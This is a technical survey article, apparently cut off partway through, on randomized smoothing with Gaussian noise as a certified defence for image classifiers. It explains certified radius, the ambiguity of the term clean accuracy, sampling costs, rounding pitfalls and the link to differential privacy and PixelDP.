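# Gaussian noise as a certified defence: clean accuracy against certified radius

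## What do the noise, the certified radius and the privacy budget measure?

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". It can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on one that someone has altered by an amount too small to see. Randomized smoothing defends against such alterations by adding random Gaussian noise (noise from the bell-shaped normal distribution) to many copies of the picture, running the classifier on each copy and returning the most common label. The method has a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change that label. The noise usually lowers accuracy, and much of the research on smoothing concerns how much accuracy is lost for a given guarantee. Gaussian noise is also used in machine learning to hide the individual records that a model learned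 from. The mathematics of the two uses overlaps, and researchers often use the same words for different things.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction they calculated would increase the network's error. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so the two pictures look identical to a person.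 GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

A guarantee about small changes needs a measure of their size. For Gaussian noise this is usually the l2 (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or 1000 pixels by 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such as the panda, has 150,528 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.5. An invisible change can therefore have a larger l2 distance than turning one value from black to white.

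### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

The evidence for many defences against adversarial examples is that known attacks fail against them. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time, with or without the defence, so the 0.5% described only the older attacks. Cohen and colleagues write that the most one can conclude from a defence of this kind is that a specific attack did not find an adversarial example.

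A certificate proves that a classifier's prediction for one input stays the same under every change up to a stated distance, including changes that no existing attack would find. A wrong label can also be certified, because the proof concerns only whether the label changes. The certified distance is a lower bound, so the nearest adversarial example may be much further away. For randomized smoothing, the proof relies on random sampling, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of a false certificate at 0.1% per image.

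### The two classifiers and the radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier $f$, the base classifier. From it one builds the smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. A common setting, $\sigma = 0.25$, is about 64 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which makes a picture look very grainy. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this noise has a typical l2 length of about 97, far longer than any change the method certifies. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

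Under the noise, $f$ returns its most frequent class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The certified radius $R$ is the l2 distance within which the label of $g$ provably does not change. It equals $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it grows with the noise level $\sigma$ and with the top class's lead over the runner-up. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

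Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier $g$ labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong answers as zero. Suppose $g$ labels four of five test images correctly, with radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and mislabels the fifth with a radius of 0.8. Certified accuracy is then 80% at radius 0, 60% at 0.25 and 40% at 0.5. The ACR is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0)/5 = 0.4.

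The ACR is convenient because it is one number, but it can mislead badly. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$. One always returns the same label, so it is perfectly stable and right half the time. The other returns the correct label on 90% of noisy draws for every image, so its majority vote is always right. With 50 draws per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 draws its ACR is lower, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 or more it is higher again, at 0.913 against 0.909 for 200 draws.

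This happens because the radius climbs very steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues want the field to drop the ACR and report the whole distribution of $p_A$. They are probably right, but the ACR is hard to avoid in the literature. They found that eight of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed a record with a customised model reported it.

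### Three numbers that go by the name "clean accuracy"

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Once smoothing enters, that phrase can refer to three different numbers.

Clean accuracy can mean the accuracy of the base classifier $f$ when it runs once on each image, with no noise added. *RRISE* (2026), which estimates certified radii with a surrogate model, records the "clean base-model prediction" for analysis but computes certified accuracy from the smoothed prediction.

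Another quantity is the accuracy of a single noisy draw, measured by adding noise once, running $f$ once, and averaging over images and draws. Sun and colleagues mean the per-image version of this when they describe $p_A$ as the accuracy of the base model on noisy data.

The last is the accuracy of the majority vote, $g$. Cohen and colleagues call it "standard accuracy", and it equals certified accuracy at radius 0. Sun and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of images with $p_A$ of at least 0.5, which is also based on the majority vote.

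The vote can be much more accurate than a single draw, or much less. If $f$ is right on 60% of draws for every image, single-draw accuracy is 60% and the vote is right on every image. Suppose instead that $f$ is right on 95% of draws for half the images and on 45% for the other half, where one wrong class takes all the remaining draws. Single-draw accuracy is then 70%, but the vote's accuracy is 50%.

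A smoothed classifier's measured accuracy also depends on how the vote is taken. Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 100 draws per image, it was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 draws, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. Their certification run at the same noise level gave 67%. This gap may arise because certification needs a class that wins more than half of all draws, while plain prediction only needs the top class to beat the runner-up convincingly. However, the certification run also used a sample of only 500 images.

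These distinctions matter when a results table lists clean accuracy beside certified accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and 44.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.75. If the 85.4% is the majority vote's accuracy, the difference between the two figures is the share of images that the vote gets right but cannot certify at that radius. If it is the accuracy of the base classifier without noise, the difference also includes any accuracy lost to smoothing.

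### The privacy budget and two kinds of neighbour

Differential privacy comes from work on databases, where the danger is that published results reveal something about one person's record. The remedy is to randomise the computation so that its results would look much the same with or without that record. In the form that Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, use, a random procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

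$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives a stricter guarantee. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ no outcome can become more than about 1.11 times as likely when one neighbour replaces the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\epsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\epsilon = 8$ it is almost 3,000.

How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the largest change in the function's output per unit of change in its input. Take a count of the patients in a hospital who have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so $\Delta = 1$. The Gaussian mechanism computes the true answer and adds Gaussian noise to it. Its classical form, which Cohen and colleagues restate in an appendix, guarantees $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for $\epsilon$ up to 1 when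 the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ this comes to about $4.8\,\Delta/\epsilon$. The hospital would add noise with a standard deviation of roughly five patients to get $\epsilon = 1$, and twice that to get $\epsilon = 0.5$.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify what "neighbouring" means, and this causes most of the confusion between privacy and robustness. In private machine learning, the inputs $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ in one record, and the random procedure is the whole training run. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) instead treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most 1, in l2 or another norm, and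 the random procedure is one noisy prediction. The resulting certificate, PixelDP, uses the differential-privacy inequality to bound how far a small change to the image can move the class scores.

For a model that reads chest X-rays, the guarantee under the training-set meaning is that the finished model would probably be much the same if Mrs Smith's scan had never been in the training data. Under the image meaning, the guarantee is that the model's answer on her scan stays the same when someone alters the scan slightly. Neither guarantee implies the other, since a smoothed classifier may have memorised half its training set and a privately trained model may change its answer after an invisible alteration. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting training data. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since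 used the image meaning to protect the input that a user submits. If every input within distance $R$ gets the same answer, someone who sees the answer learns little about which of them the user sent.

### Where the noise goes in

| Where Gaussian noise enters | What it protects | Symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input image, at prediction | The prediction, against small changes to the image | $\sigma$ |
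| Internal layer, at prediction | The prediction, against small changes to the image | $\sigma$, scaled by the sensitivity $\Delta$ of the layers before it |
| Class scores, at prediction | The prediction, if $\Delta$ measures changes to the image; the training records, if $\Delta$ measures the effect of one record | $\tau$ |
| Training images | Usually nothing by itself; it gets the base classifier used to noisy images | $\sigma$, normally the same value as at prediction |
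| Gradients, in training | The training records | $\rho$, multiplied by the clipping length $C$ |

The last row is DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. For each example, ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights would reduce the error on that example, and then steps along the average. As *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) describes it, DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$. This clipping fixes the sensitivity, because no single example can move the sum by more than $C$. DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho C$ to the sum to hide each example's contribution. The training noise $\rho$ multiplies $C$ and isn't measured in pixel units, so $\rho = 1$ can't be meaningfully compared with $\sigma = 1$.

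In smoothing, adding noise to the training images is a form of data augmentation. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the noise in training differs from the noise at prediction, and that too little training noise seems worse than too much. Privacy researchers also add noise to training inputs, a method called "input perturbation", but they choose the amount to meet a privacy budget, so it protects the records. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two purposes with the terms "privacy noise" and "robustness noise".

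In the privacy literature, "output perturbation" often means noise on the trained weights rather than on the class scores, because the procedure under study is usually the learning algorithm, whose output is a trained model. Jarin and Eshete use the term this way and reserve "prediction perturbation" for noise on the model's predictions. *Data Heterogeneity Differential Privacy* (2020) likewise defines output perturbation as noise "added directly to the final model". The output noise $\tau$ in the table therefore corresponds to prediction perturbation, and results on noisy weights don't directly apply to it.

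The effect of Gaussian noise on the certified radius depends on where the noise is added. At the input, $\sigma$ multiplies the radius directly, but too much noise erases the image and lowers $p_A$. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average certified radius rose with $\sigma$ up to a point somewhere between 0.50 and 1.00 and then declined. Gradient noise does not appear in the radius formula, so it can affect the radius only through how good a base classifier training produces. Wu and colleagues found that standard private training does not give strong certificates.

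## Why does Gaussian noise on the input guarantee a radius?

Nobody can test every small change to an image, so a certificate has to cover all of them with one argument. For the smoothed classifier, the argument relies on the noise and requires no knowledge of the network. When two images are close, their noisy copies are so alike that no classifier can treat the two sets very differently. Lecuyer and colleagues derived a radius from differential privacy, and Cohen and colleagues later turned this observation into an exact radius, which is much larger.

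### The theorem

Let $f$ be any base classifier. Suppose that on noisy copies of an image $x$, $f$ returns class $c_A$ with probability at least $p_A$ and returns each other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier $g$ returns $c_A$ at $x+\delta$ for every change $\delta$ whose l2 length is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

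$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$.

All the other classes together have probability at most $1-p_A$, so $1-p_A$ is always a safe value for $p_B$. The normal curve is symmetric, which means $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the formula shrinks to

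$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This radius is positive only if $p_A$ exceeds one half. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$ when $p_A = 0.99$ and about 0.32 when $p_A = 0.90$. For an image with $p_A = 0.99$ at $\sigma = 0.25$, raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 increases the radius only if $p_A$ stays above about 0.88.

The theorem assumes nothing about the size, architecture or training of $f$. The base classifier can even be random, provided that each answer is independent of earlier ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a program that breaks this condition by returning one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. A test with 100,000 draws would get the same class every time and certify a label that later changes.

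### The proof

Let $r$ be the l2 length of $\delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud centred on $x+\delta$. We know only that $f$ returns $c_A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. We need to find the smallest share of the second cloud on which $f$ could return $c_A$.

Imagine an opponent who designs $f$ and wants the label to change at $x+\delta$. The opponent must give $c_A$ a region that holds probability $p_A$ in the first cloud, and wants that region to hold as little probability as possible in the second. The useful quantity is how much denser the second cloud is than the first at a point $u$. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

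$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(u)}{\mu_x(u)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta^T(u-x) - r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends on $u$ only through $\delta^T(u-x)$, which measures how far $u$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the change. The ratio increases as $u$ moves in that direction, from $x$ towards the altered image.

The opponent's best plan is to assign $c_A$ to the points with the lowest ratios, adding points until the region holds probability $p_A$ in the first cloud. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Let $t$ be the highest ratio in the opponent's region. Any other region with the same probability in the first cloud must replace some of these points with points whose ratios are above $t$, which raises the probability in the second cloud.

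The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Only the position along $\delta$ matters now, so a problem with 150,528 dimensions (for a 224 by 224 colour image) has become a problem with one. Along that line the noise is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the region to hold probability $p_A$, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$. The altered image is closer to the boundary by $r$, so its noisy copies land in the region with probability

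$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Every other base classifier with the same $p_A$ returns $c_A$ with at least this probability. The class $c_A$ therefore keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $r < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$ again. After a change of length 0.1 to the input, the share of votes for $c_A$ is still at least 97%. After 0.3 it is at least 87%, and after 0.5 at least 63%. After 0.6 the lower limit is 47%, so the label might have changed.

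For the version with $p_B$, we also need to bound how much the runner-up can gain. By the same lemma, the runner-up gains most when its region is a half-space on the far side, whose probability rises from $p_B$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The top class stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula for $R$.

Cohen and colleagues also mention a more general result that implies the theorem, which other researchers published soon afterwards. It applies to any function with values from 0 to 1, averaged over the noise. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to this average gives a score that changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance the image moves. The probability of $c_A$ is one such average, so an image with a score of 2.33 can move by $2.33\sigma$ before the score could reach zero, where $c_A$ has exactly half the votes.

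### Why no larger radius is possible

The opponent's half-space classifier is a valid base classifier with exactly the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If the change $\delta$ is longer than $R$, smoothing that classifier gives a different label at $x+\delta$ than at $x$. Someone who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ can't rule this classifier out, and so can't certify any change longer than $R$, in any direction. Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight in this sense. Gaussian noise suits the l2 distance because the changes one can certify from these probabilities form exactly an l2 ball.

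For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. If $x$ is at distance $d$ from the boundary, then $p_A = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, and the formula gives $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(d/\sigma)) = d$ for any $\sigma$. Smoothing also leaves the predictions of such a classifier unchanged. Neural networks aren't linear, so their smoothed versions may be stable well beyond $R$, but proving this would require knowing more about the network than its class probabilities under noise at $x$.

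The shorter formula, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, gives a smaller radius than the full one when the votes against $c_A$ are spread over many classes. If $\sigma = 0.25$, the top class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 and the shorter one gives 0.06. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, point out that the published experiments of Cohen and colleagues used only the shorter formula. They found that the shorter formula gives larger radii than an older bound, based on Rényi divergence, only where the top two classes account for nearly all the votes. Elsewhere the older bound gives significantly larger radii. They expect the difference to matter most for datasets whose classes overlap in meaning.

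### CERTIFY: from votes to a radius

CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, selects the most common predicted class among 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how many of $n = 100{,}000$ new noisy copies the classifier assigns to that class. From this count $k$, it computes $\underline{p_A}$, a lower bound on the true probability of that class under the noise, which holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0.001$. CERTIFY reports the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$ if the bound exceeds one half and abstains otherwise.

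The 100,000 draws have to be separate from the first 100, which are used to guess the top class. Suppose that two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half. Whichever class leads in a sample will have more than half of that sample, so using the same sample to pick the leader and measure its lead doubles the chance of a false certificate. Guessing the wrong class from the first 100 draws does little harm, because a class that isn't the true winner rarely gets a lower bound above one half.

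The lower bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or more votes in $n$ draws is exactly $\alpha$. Statistics libraries compute it as a quantile of the Beta distribution, and *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image fingerprints known as perceptual hashes, writes it as

$$\underline{p_A} = F^{-1}_{\text{Beta}(k,\;n-k+1)}(\alpha).$$

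If 99,000 of 100,000 votes agree, the lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is about 0.989. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is then 0.57, compared with 0.58 if $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.99. If 990 of 1,000 votes agree, the observed share is the same, but the bound is only about 0.976 and the radius falls to 0.49.

Over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a failure probability of $\alpha = 0.001$ per image allows up to ten false certificates on average. A stricter $\alpha$ has little downside, as the next calculation shows.

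### The ceiling on any reported radius

Suppose that $f$ returns the same class on every image, so that the true radius is infinite. All $n$ votes agree, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $p$ for which $p^n = \alpha$. CERTIFY can therefore never report more than

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ the ceiling rises very slowly with the number of draws:

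| Draws $n$ | Largest possible $\underline{p_A}$ | Ceiling | Ceiling at $\sigma = 0.25$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 $\sigma$ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 $\sigma$ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 $\sigma$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 $\sigma$ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 $\sigma$ | 1.09 |

Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. With 100,000 draws, cutting $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

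The ceiling explains why, in almost every published plot, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.25$ with 100,000 draws each. Certified accuracy was 46.8% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, which is beyond the ceiling of 0.95. A zero may only mean that the sampling budget was too small for that radius at that noise level. Because the ceiling depends on the number of draws, results from 10,000 and 100,000 draws aren't directly comparable at large radii, even if the models are identical.

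### The cost of sampling, and two ways to cut it

Each draw requires one forward pass, a complete run of the network on a noisy image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input, which is especially hard on small devices that can't run many copies in parallel. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 hours. Prediction without a radius takes only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 draws.

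Some methods save passes by stopping early on easy images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *RRISE*, two such methods used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 passes per image out of a maximum of 10,000. Two papers from 2026 save many more passes by weakening the guarantee.

*RRISE* moves the sampling to before deployment. Its developers run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record how the votes split. They then fine-tune a second network, the surrogate, to predict that split from the image without noise. The surrogate can be overconfident, so they measure its overconfidence on held-out images and choose an offset that corrects for it on most of them. For a new image, they run the surrogate once, subtract the offset from its predicted top-class probability, and use the result in the radius formula.

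The surrogate's certified accuracy is close to that of sampling. At radius 0 on CIFAR-10, it was 70.26%, against 70.88% with 10,000 draws, and the largest gap on any of four datasets was 0.84 percentage points. The surrogate takes less total computation than full sampling after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries. This is roughly the number of training images, as expected, because preparing each one takes as much computation as certifying one query. Compared with methods that stop early, the surrogate takes less computation only after about 180,000 to 210,000 queries.

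*RRISE* gives up the guarantee for each input. In CERTIFY, the 0.1% chance of failure comes only from the random noise, so the guarantee holds for any image, including one chosen by an attacker. With the surrogate, the chance of failure is an average over images that resemble the held-out ones. In the main comparison that chance is 25% for both the surrogate and the sampling methods, although *RRISE* also tests levels down to 1%. I think a more important problem is that the surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once, without noise, so an attacker can look for a small change that makes it overconfident. An image built this way doesn't resemble the held-out images, so the calibration doesn't cover it. The surrogate's certificate is most useful for measuring the stability of unaltered images.

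*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes ProxC, a method that keeps some protection against altered inputs. ProxC adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and picks the lowest value at which noisy copies of the images that fail the certificate rarely pass. Only those images can lead to a false approval.

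False approvals must be rare even under attack. To keep them at or below 5% when an attacker can move the image by $r$, the rate on unaltered images must be at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma)$, which uses the same shift as the proof. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is 2.7% for $r = 0.14$ and 0.4% for $r = 0.5$. For $r = 0.75$ it is 0.08%. 500 images are too few to confirm a rate that low, and the basic version of ProxC has no results at that radius.

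On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a ResNet-50 network, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared ProxC with smoothing at 2,000 draws. ProxC used 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label by majority vote. Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 was 48.5% for ProxC and 56.1% for smoothing, and the gap widened at radius 0.5, to 28.0% against 47.6%. ProxC can also serve as a filter, so that the full certificate runs only on images it rejects. At radius 0.14 this took 829 passes per image on average and certified slightly more images than full smoothing, which is possible because some of ProxC's approvals may be false.

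The 5% limit is an average over future images. The error rate can be higher for a particular class or if the kind of images changes. An unlucky set of calibration images can also push it over the limit, as in one experiment where it reached 5.79%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for jobs that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. That advice seems right, because an attacker who needs only one success can look for the images on which the method errs.

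### Rounding errors can break the certificate

The proof treats pixel values as real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein built a classifier of a single number $x$ that exploits the rounding. It returns class 1 if $(x - a) + a$ equals $x$, where $a = 210/255$, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal. On a computer, they were equal in essentially all of 100,000 draws of noise around $a$, but in only 46% of draws around 0. Standard smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified class 1 within a distance of 1.26 of $a$, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would have given 1.9. Yet the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at 0, which is 0.82 from $a$ and therefore inside the certified radius.

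The certificate fails because the rounded sums still carry information about the starting point. Two nearby images should have noisy copies that overlap almost completely, but after rounding, some sums that are possible from one starting value are impossible from the other. If this rules out about 1% of the sums for each pixel value, then over half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is about $0.99^{1536}$, or two in ten million. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they had regrouped into two classes, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

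They fixed the problem by rounding noisy pixels to the usual grid of 1/255 and drawing the rounded values directly, from probabilities computed with high precision. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies, since it holds for any base classifier. Certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 when all images shared the same noise, and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each image. Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample can then affect many images.

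The rounding fix barely changed certified accuracy for ordinary trained networks. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.5, accuracy was 60.0% with the fix and 60.2% without it, a difference of one image in 500. Rounding therefore probably hasn't distorted published results much. However, a dishonest vendor could exploit it to pass a certification test, which Voráček and Hein compare to carmakers programming diesel engines to detect emissions tests. The fix adds so little overhead that there is no good reason to leave it out.

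### What an l2 ball leaves out

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single value rather than the l2 distance. Changing each of $d$ values by $\epsilon$ gives an l2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change to every value only if $\epsilon$ is less than about 0.0013, which is about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers about 2.3 steps.

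Goodfellow and colleagues changed every value in their panda image by 0.007. The change was invisible, but its l2 length is about 2.7. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 draws, CERTIFY can't report a radius above 1.9, so it could not have certified the panda against that change. With $\sigma = 1$ it could, if the network classified at least 99.7% of the extremely noisy copies as a panda.

Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing need not get weaker as images get larger, even though the formula for $R$ doesn't contain the number of pixels, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can take four times the $\sigma$ and get four times the radius. But enlarging two images from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 also multiplies the l2 distance between them by four, so the protection stays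 about the same relative to the differences between images.

The guarantee is even less useful against rotations and shifts. Shifting a picture by one pixel can change a large share of its pixel values, and the l2 length of the change may be far beyond any radius that smoothing can certify, even though a person would see the same picture.

### Is a certificate security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and may even harm security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. An attacker who has moved an image into the wrong class can therefore obtain a certificate for it. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with probability 0.75, which certifies every input and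 is useless. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

They also worry that certificates narrow an attacker's search by showing where adversarial examples can't be, so they want only trusted people to see the certificates. Another concern is that an attacker can switch to a distance that the certificate doesn't cover. Finally, they warn of "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" may persuade the people running a system that they need no other protection.

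The central point is correct, but it matters less if one can limit how far an attacker can move an image. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.6 for the submitted image. The clean original is then within the certified ball, so $g$ gives it the same label and the attack has not changed the prediction. This works without knowing whether the image was altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with such a limit. The difficulty is that the mathematics does not supply the limit. If an attacker can move the image by 3, the image may end up deep inside the wrong class and still have a large certified radius.

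Hiding certificates probably achieves little against an attacker who has a copy of the model, since anyone who can run the base classifier can run CERTIFY. It may help more when outsiders see only the final label.

Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection is not necessarily better than none, because a false sense of security could lead people to neglect other defences. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use privacy guarantees as advertising. The argument is plausible, but they have no data on how people who run certified classifiers respond.

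An attacker can also do damage without changing the label. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly shorter than $R$ can bring the votes so close to even that the prediction procedure, which uses far fewer draws than certification, abstains most of the time. In a system that has to act on every image, such as a car reading road signs, an abstention can be as harmful as an error. To guard against this, one can certify the smaller radius $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(0.6))$, within which the top class keeps at least 60% of the votes. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, this radius is 0.52 instead of 0.58.

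## How does differential privacy give the same kind of guarantee, and how tight is it?

PixelDP, the certificate that Lecuyer and colleagues built on differential privacy, is correct, but its radii are small. For an image with $p_A = 0.99$ under noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, it gives a radius of about 0.14, while the exact radius is 0.58. Certificates based on later notions of privacy recover most of the difference, and one recovers all of it.

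In this section, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are the privacy parameters. The change to the image, written as $\delta$ in the previous section, is now $v$, and its l2 length is still $r$.

### From a privacy inequality to a certificate

PixelDP adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image $x$ each time it runs the network, so the score $A_k(x)$, between 0 and 1, that the network gives class $k$ is random. PixelDP predicts the class with the highest expected score $E[A_k(x)]$. If the network outputs 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest, the expected scores are the vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, and PixelDP makes the same prediction as the smoothed classifier $g$.

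The random scoring procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-PixelDP for changes of size $L$ if the differential-privacy inequality holds for any two images $x$ and $x'$ at most $L$ apart and any set $S$ of outputs:

$$P[A(x)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[A(x')\in S] + \delta.$$

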